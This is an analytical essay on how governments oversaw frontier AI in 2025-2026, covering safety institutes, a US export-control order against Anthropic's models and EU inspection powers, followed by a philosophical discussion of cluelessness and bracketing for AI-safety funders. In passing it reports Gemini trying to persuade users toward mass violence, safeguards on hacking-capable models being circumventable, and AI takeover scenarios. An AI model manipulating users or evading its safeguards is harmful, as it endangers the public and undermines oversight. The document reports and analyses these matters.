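Both institutes outlasted the governments that created them. Labour took office in Britain in July 2024 and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute put more emphasis on crime and national security, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration canceled Biden's order but kept the American institute. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to help industry develop standards and to measure demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

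The new names probably helped, because politicians who disliked "safety" as a reason for regulating companies could still support security or innovation. Germany has since set up its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The narrower missions also happened to suit later developments, since both institutes already listed hacking among their subjects when models with strong hacking skills appeared in 2026.

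Both test models before release, and Founders Pledge considers this work excellent, but they lack the authority to make companies take part. Participation was also voluntary under the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, which let developers give agencies up to 30 days of early access to check a model's hacking skills.

Ten days later, the government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Anthropic says it had tested the model with government officials and been assured that it was safe. Cato says the government then justified its restrictions with verbal evidence, and that no expert-led evaluation was reported. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, had its own testers at NIST. Their institute had survived, but nothing made public shows that its work decided the matter.

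Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, went further, telling Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as quoted by PYMNTS. This is too harsh on the government as a whole, which had employed AI testers for two years, but fairer as a description of the effort to build a system for approving releases, which needs different skills and far more people.

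Britain's institute had a different weakness, which was that it depended on companies' goodwill and therefore also on the goodwill of those companies' governments. The June order covered every foreign national worldwide, so on its face it applied to British government testers too.

Testing before release also comes too late for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Afterward, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use their own models. The existing institutes could do much of this work, but they would first need the right to demand information.

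The European Union has the opposite problem. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But Founders Pledge says the Commission's AI Office lacked the staff to test for one of the risks it covers, models that manipulate people. In the first half of the year, the charity gave two nonprofits $700,000 to develop those tests. One of them, FAR.AI, had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, even though it refused a direct request for the same thing. After learning of this, Google cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. Most laboratories don't track manipulation as a dangerous capability in their own safety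 policies, so outside testers found a problem that would not have triggered those policies.

Expertise is also easy to lose. Founders Pledge reports that political support for Britain's institute has weakened and argues that defending it now costs far less than rebuilding it later. The charity was explaining a $100,000 grant to help defend the institute, so it had a reason to emphasize the danger. Its general point is still plausible, because a government can close an institute in a day but would need years to hire a similar team.

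### How an export law took two models offline

Under US export law, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before sending certain technology abroad or sharing it with a foreign national. It can also impose this requirement privately by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

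On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the US, access to either of two AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Reuters (2026) saw the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

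Anthropic could not block only foreigners on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the government's action its most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

On June 26 a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to return for approved organizations, including some that defend critical infrastructure. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls on both models, ending an episode that had lasted 19 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

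The law firm Mayer Brown explains how far the letter stretched the law. Earlier AI rules had covered a model's weights, the files needed to run it, but the letter covered the model itself. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Finally, in an unprecedented step, the letter used provisions about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

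The order worked without anyone settling these questions. Shortly before June 12, another Just Security article had predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis. Commerce cited a law, Anthropic complied the same day, and a customer's lawsuit was still pending on June 30. A company with products to sell may lose less money if it satisfies an official in three weeks than if it wins in court after a year.

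Soon the government didn't need a letter. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* says OpenAI had not originally planned this and did it at the White House's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this should not become the long-term default.

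### Does a power used for an unplanned purpose count as good preparation?

The export law carried over to AI quickly, judged by the same standard as the influenza studies. Congress had written it to keep technology from rivals, and eight years later the government used it to take two AI products offline within a day. According to Cato, the White House had not considered using export controls this way before. The part that carried over was the government's power to give one company a binding instruction without first spending months writing a general rule.

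The rest of the law fitted the problem badly because it distinguishes people by nationality. If a model's safeguards can fail, an American criminal is as much of a concern as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept access and the danger at home would have remained. Because it couldn't, people who defend hospitals and power grids lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. A laboratory that prepares to restrict access quickly should therefore be able to do so by type of customer or task.

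We also can't tell how much harm the order prevented. Mayer Brown notes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, withdrawing two models protected people very little, because an attacker could have used another. An independent test could have shown who was right, but the government published none. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required.

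Secrecy made it harder to rule out worse motives. In February, the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. That speculation may be unfounded, but outsiders can't tell a justified emergency order from a grudge when an official can act privately against one company on evidence that nobody else sees.

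The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say. The concessions Anthropic made in June were about security, so the warning about speech has not come true. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a further commitment, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which the letter did not explain.

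The administration later drew up a framework for releases, which officials reportedly finished in early August but did not publish, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The center is progressive and usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, but both concluded that a supposedly voluntary system had become licensing in practice.

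An invented example shows when such a power is worth having. Suppose officials want to use it ten times. Three uses are justified and prevent 10 units of harm each. The other seven do 5 units of harm each, by cutting off useful systems or punishing companies the government dislikes. The total is 30 − 35 = −5, so the public would be better off without the power. Suppose instead that independent testers must first confirm the danger. They block five of the seven bad uses, but the delay reduces the benefit of each good one from 10 to 8. The total becomes 24 − 10 = 14. A review that takes a few days can therefore be worthwhile, though not if the harm would happen within hours. For those cases, a law could let officials act at once but make the order expire after, say, two weeks unless the testers support it.

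Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill, which would let the government block a model if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Courts could check whether a decision to block a model met this standard. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The word "imminently" is likely to cause trouble, because nobody could easily have shown that the June weaknesses would cause a disaster within days, and an unfamiliar kind of danger would be even harder to fit to the definition.

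Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that California Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" in September, after vetoing one in 2024. The November recommendations would broaden the state's power by letting it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and would add supervision by requiring routine independent testing. Officials would then have evidence about a model before deciding whether to stop it.

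### Fixed numbers, standing expertise and broad powers

| | Compute threshold | Testing institute | Export-control power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Find the few models likely to be dangerous | Measure dangerous abilities | Keep technology from rivals |
| What still worked in 2026 | Cheap screening before training | Staff could study new models | Withdrawal within a day |
| What didn't | Missed ability gained from long reasoning | Couldn't require access or action | Targeted nationality, with little public evidence |
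| How it can go wrong | Officials treat a low count as proof of safety | A government ignores or closes it | Officials use it for favors or punishment |
| How to correct it | New legislation, or a Commission decision in the EU | Staff write new tests | Courts or Congress, usually after the event |

The threshold was the most predictable of the three and adapted worst. Because it was fixed, companies could work out years ahead whether the rule would apply, but the rule took no account of a new way to make models more capable. The export power adapted best to a surprise but gave companies the least warning of how officials would use it. Testing institutes avoid much of this trade-off because they can change what they measure without gaining power over anyone, though their measurements protect people only if someone acts on them.

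Thresholds, testers and emergency powers would work better together. Testers could use a threshold to decide where to look first, while remaining free to look elsewhere, and their results could be a condition for using an emergency power. In June 2026, the US government had testers and an emergency power in the same department, but no rule connected them. EU law connects all three, though the EU's AI Office is short of testers.

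A foundation can't give officials legal authority, but it can pay for the expertise that helps them use it more safely. It should probably favor teams that could advise any of several governments. California, for example, consulted four experts on its new rules, including Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

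## Can the choice be justified if unknown effects might outweigh the known ones?

A funder who pays for tests of manipulation or a standby team of investigators can hope to see results within a few years. Many people who fund AI safety also want the whole future to go better, for everyone who will ever live. For an impartial altruist, who counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, most of what matters may lie centuries ahead, and nobody has thought of most of the ways today's grants could affect it.

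In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that impartial altruists therefore have no justification for preferring any available action to any other. DiGiovanni calls this the unawareness argument. If it is right, an impartial altruist can't justify choosing among the four strategies by their total effects.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that to justify preferring project A to project C on impartial grounds, a funder must expect A to have better consequences in total. A rule of thumb that happens to favor A isn't enough. The funder needs some reason to think that an ideal reasoner, who could add up every possible consequence, would also rank A higher.

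The second premise is that a person whose picture of the consequences is too coarse can't tell how the ideal reasoner would rank the two projects. A scenario such as "AI takes control from humans" covers an enormous number of possible worlds, some far worse than others, and a column for unlisted futures is even vaguer. The funder could make a best guess, but the evidence wouldn't favor it over many others.

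The third premise is that our picture is that coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni gives two main reasons. The first is that the largest effects depend on things without precedent, such as superintelligent AI and the settlement of space. The second is that people trying to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that make an apparently good action look bad. The dispute over human feedback is an example, since a method meant to make models safer may have brought dangerous AI closer. DiGiovanni expects more such discoveries.

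It follows that the two projects are incomparable on impartial grounds, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Even so, DiGiovanni thinks that honesty, compassion and other values still matter and can guide us.

### Why a small advantage doesn't break the tie

Incomparability is easier to understand with imprecise probabilities, which describe a person's beliefs with a range of numbers instead of one. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, uses the example of a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Saving lives might increase the population, which could speed up progress or use up resources. The benefits below are invented.

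| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose that resources have a 30% chance of running out if the donor pays for wishes. The expected value is then 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If the donor pays for malaria nets instead, they know only that the chance is between 30% and 80%. The expected value is 15 at the low end and −60 at the high end. Nets are better than wishes only if the chance is below 36%, and the donor has no basis for choosing a figure within the range.

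Under the maximality rule, one option counts as better than another only if it ranks higher under at least one set of probabilities in the range and lower under none. If neither option is better, the donor may choose either. Mogensen argued in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that this plausible rule conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed.

Now suppose the nets become slightly more effective and the 10 rises to 11. If the two charities had been exactly equal, this would make nets the better choice. But the range for nets only shifts from (−60, 15) to (−59, 16), which still includes the wish charity's 6.

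Similarly, project A's expected value in the invented example was 1.4 units higher than project C's. If unknown effects could move that gap by up to 20 units in either direction, A's lead could be anywhere from −18.6 to 21.4 units. A slightly larger known lead wouldn't settle the choice, because A would need a known lead of more than 20 units before the funder could call it better.

### Six ways to rank actions anyway

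The most familiar reply is that unknown effects cancel out. Any grant changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and one of those people might become a tyrant or a great scientist. William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, thinks the chance that such accidents do harm cancels out the chance that they do good. DiGiovanni objects that learning about one new consequence should change what we expect from the undiscovered ones, so they won't stay balanced. Our clues about these effects also conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

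Both are partly right. We know nothing about which births a grant will cause, so it is reasonable to assume that any tyrants and scientists among them balance out. But we do have arguments about whether a safety method will speed up AI, and assuming that those for and against are exactly equal would be a guess.

If a grant's known effects are a fair sample of all its effects, and eight out of ten are good, then most of the unknown ones may be good too. But people don't discover effects at random, and DiGiovanni suggests that we may notice the ones we find interesting. Nobody knows whether the sample is biased toward good effects or bad ones, and assuming that it is unbiased is also a guess. Reviewing old grants for good and bad surprises could improve a funder's judgment about the next five years, but nobody can count the surprises over the next thousand years.

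A third approach is to use methods that have worked before. Its defenders argue that someone in 1800 who knew nothing of antibiotics or nuclear weapons could still have done well by promoting peace and careful thought. DiGiovanni replies that whatever made a strategy work in familiar conditions could mislead us on an unfamiliar scale. Life in the two centuries after 1800 still depended on human bodies and human economies, and even the record of those centuries looks worse if we count the animals in factory farms.

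The cases from public health and cryptography support DiGiovanni on this point. Preparation helped there when the old and new emergencies had something in common, such as the spike protein, but nobody can name a similar link between a grant made in 2026 and a civilization spread across the galaxy. He does propose learning more from history by comparing forecasting methods across fields where discoveries overturn earlier conclusions at different rates. This could show which methods remain most reliable as such discoveries become more common. Without those studies, past success is too weak a guide to the far future to break this kind of tie.

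Simple arguments look safer because they have fewer steps that can fail. An argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only a 33% chance of being right at every step. DiGiovanni accepts that any one complicated effect is unlikely, but there may be so many of them that together they matter more than the simple ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a grant has an 80% chance of a direct benefit of 10 units, worth 8 on average. It also has 100 indirect effects, each with a 5% chance of doing 10 units of good or harm. If the indirect effects are all good or all harmful, they add or subtract 50 units on average.

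The best answer is that the unknown effects probably don't all point the same way. If each were independently as likely to be good as bad, their total would typically be about 5 units in one direction or the other, which is less than the direct benefit. But this reasoning fails if many of the effects depend on one question, such as whether faster AI progress is good. A funder who relies on simple arguments should therefore look for such questions, because a mistake about one could make the funder wrong about the direction of many effects at once.

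Other people try to influence lock-in, meaning near-future events that would settle things permanently, such as human extinction or an AI takeover. They don't have to predict centuries of history, because what follows such an event would be fairly predictable. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing which outcome is better doesn't tell us which actions lead to it. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who points out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

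An action can also be hard to judge even when it mostly does what its supporters want. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a project cuts the chance of an AI takeover by six percentage points, raising the chance of a good future by five points and the chance of a permanent human tyranny by one. If the good future is 1 to 20 units better than the takeover and the tyranny is 1 to 20 units worse, the project's value ranges from 0.05 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.15 to 0.05 × 20 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99.

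The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill answer that reasonable ranges aren't this wide. They don't think any reasonable range of estimates includes work on AI risk saving as few as 0.001 lives per $100 on average. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Greaves and MacAskill's answer is more convincing for work whose effects people can observe, such as fixing a known security hole, than for work that changes how countries compete over AI.

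The last response is to build capacity for wiser successors, who can decide once they know more. This resembles preserving option value, but the land model assumes that the later owner has the same goals and that waiting has no side effects. DiGiovanni argues that the "punt to the future" approach has much the same problems as aiming at lock-in. A movement that gains influence may draw the wrong people's attention to AI, and its successors may use their power for something else. Even a donor who quietly saves money might inspire others to hold back from an urgent project.

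Saving money and doing research privately still seem less likely to backfire than building a movement, because fewer people react to them. DiGiovanni says that anyone who thinks the argument doesn't apply to such cautious steps should choose them over more popular projects to which it does apply. *The Learning Trap* (July 2026) uses simulated agents to test the case for exploring, comparing agents that act on precise best guesses with agents whose beliefs are imprecise. DiGiovanni grants that exploring first and acting later would be worthwhile given enough time, but nobody knows how much time we have, or how much harm the exploring might do first.

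### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Kollin and colleagues instead propose bracketing, in which a person bases her decision on the effects she can weigh and sets aside those she is clueless about. In the charity example, the nets are clearly better for the two children taken together, but the effect on future people is indeterminate, so the donor brackets out the future people and buys nets. On this view, she still has a reason to save the child even though she can't weigh the effects on future people, and she doesn't have to assume that those effects add up to zero.

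In the bottom-up version, the donor considers each person separately and sets aside everyone for whom the better option is unclear. In the other, top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she can tell which option is better overall.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose a policy takes 1 unit from Ann, gives 10 units to either Ben or Carla, and takes 2 from the other. The chance that Ben gets the 10 units could be anything from 10% to 90%. The policy might be bad on average for Ben, and the same is true for Carla, so the bottom-up version ignores them both and rejects the policy because Ann loses. Yet the three of them gain 7 units in total whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it never rejects an option that has a better total in every possible case.

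*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the other, bottom-up version. On this view, reasons to help people come from individuals, and only Ann has a clear complaint. DiGiovanni writes that the essay moved him toward the bottom-up version, but he doubts that either version will guide real decisions, because malaria nets probably help some people in the far future and harm others. He also worries that the way we group effects is arbitrary, and a different grouping may favor a different action.

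If bracketing works, it generally favors projects with visible near-term benefits. Kollin and colleagues see bracketing as a challenge to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. But it doesn't rule out AI safety work. A funder could leave later generations out of the calculation and still support work that clearly benefits people alive today by protecting them from a cyberattack by AI agents.

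### Best guesses and a train with no announced border

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, held a week of essays criticizing the unawareness argument. It drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges did not award the top prize of up to $50,000, and their minds had "not been significantly changed". Their verdict isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound, because the three judges were DiGiovanni, one of his co-authors on bracketing, and Mogensen, who had made a similar argument in 2019.

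In the first-place essay, Elliott Thornley identifies an exception to the claim that no preference is ever justified. Suppose that project A scores 10 in one future and 0 in another, project B scores 0 and 10, and a third project scores 4 in both. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an expected score of 5 in each future, so it beats the third project however likely each future is. This reasoning can eliminate some bad options, but it gives no reason to choose A over B. According to *Results*, one judge doubted that we can identify such options in practice.

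Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, suggested replacing the yes-or-no answer with a degree of preference. One formula he gives as an example subtracts the midpoint of one option's range from the midpoint of the other's, then divides by half the sum of their widths. Applied to the charities, it gives (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5 = −0.76, a fairly strong preference for granting wishes. But if the highest plausible chance of running out of resources were 40% instead of 80%, the result would be (7.5 − 6) ÷ 7.5 = 0.2, which favors nets. The preference therefore depends on where the range ends, and one judge's main concern, in *Results*, was that nobody knows such endpoints exactly.

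Many people would rather act on their best guess. One argument for doing so, which DiGiovanni attributes to Lewis, is that people forecast difficult political events better than chance, so similar thinking should identify the best actions at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that people beat chance when judging total consequences, and that our guesses may follow our biases instead. AI forecasts give some support to each side, since forecasters did fairly well a year ahead but much worse over longer periods.

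Another objection is that we are also unaware of possibilities in everyday decisions, such as choosing lunch, yet nobody concludes that we can't make them. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. We can compare two lunches because the comparison gives the same result however we fill in the missing details. He trusts intuition when people understand how an action produces its effects and have repeatedly succeeded in similar cases, but he thinks neither condition holds for the far future.

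Another argument, a pragmatic one described in *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), is that if the unawareness argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. A commenter on *Cluelessness* similarly argued that the unawareness argument can't affect a decision because it never favors a different action. DiGiovanni replies that our other values may favor one. That seems right when those values conflict with the best guess. A funder choosing between two harmless research grants can reasonably follow a best guess about the far future, but that guess is a poor excuse for deceiving the public or endangering people today.

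*The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), a short story from the same week, is about where clear cases end and hopeless ones begin. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but nobody tells them where that happens. At the first stop, they decide whether to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. Later stops involve an AI trying to wipe out humanity, then a group of bioengineers, then nuclear weapons, and finally building an AI safety community. Each case is a little less certain than the last. For example, the survivors of an attack that failed to kill everyone might become better at preventing the next one, so stopping the first attack could conceivably raise the risk of extinction.

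*The Train to Arbitraryland* grants that the border may come before any choice that real people face, but asks why it must. DiGiovanni accepts that we could compare some actions if we had much more evidence and better models, but he thinks we are probably clueless about every pair of actions at present. A single realistic exception would disprove this claim, but the story doesn't offer one. A reader also objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-term result, which descriptions of real choices never do. Neither side has shown where the border is.

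### Preventing a catastrophe in the next ten years

The argument is much weaker if the goal is narrower. Suppose a funder wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next ten years and ignores everything later. Unknown effects can still matter, but fewer of them have time to develop, and people can check some results along the way. If unknown effects could change project A's lead of 1.4 over project C by at most 1 unit in either direction, A would stay ahead by 0.4 to 2.4.

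Some comparisons are fairly clear over a short horizon. A laboratory that stops a hacking test after a serious alert makes an attack during that test less likely, and the lost day of research will rarely matter as much. The historical cases are also more relevant, because the emergencies of the next few years will probably require some familiar tasks. But even over this period, some effects are disputed. People still disagree about whether training with human feedback sped up AI development by weeks or years, and the size of that speedup could determine whether it raised or lowered the risk within ten years.

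Under a strict ten-year limit, delaying a catastrophe from 2035 to 2037 would also count as a complete success. A better limit is the period over which someone can explain how the work would have its effect, which may be two years for a test of one model and 20 years for a law.

An impartial altruist can't adopt the narrower goal just because it is easier to evaluate, since people born in 2100 count as much as anyone. Bracketing would provide a reason to adopt it, if its problems can be solved. Others have reasons that don't depend on the total good. A government has duties to its citizens, and a laboratory shouldn't endanger people with its products, whatever the effects on the far future. A foundation can decide that its mission is to protect people over the next few decades.

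A funder who adopts the narrower goal can no longer defend AI safety by pointing to trillions of future lives. The work has to compete with malaria nets, which Kollin and colleagues say can save a life for a few thousand dollars. Suppose that $100 million of safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by 0.01 percentage points. It then saves 80,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, and is probably the better choice. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 points, each life costs $12,500, and the nets are better. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, but evidence from the next few years could help narrow the range.
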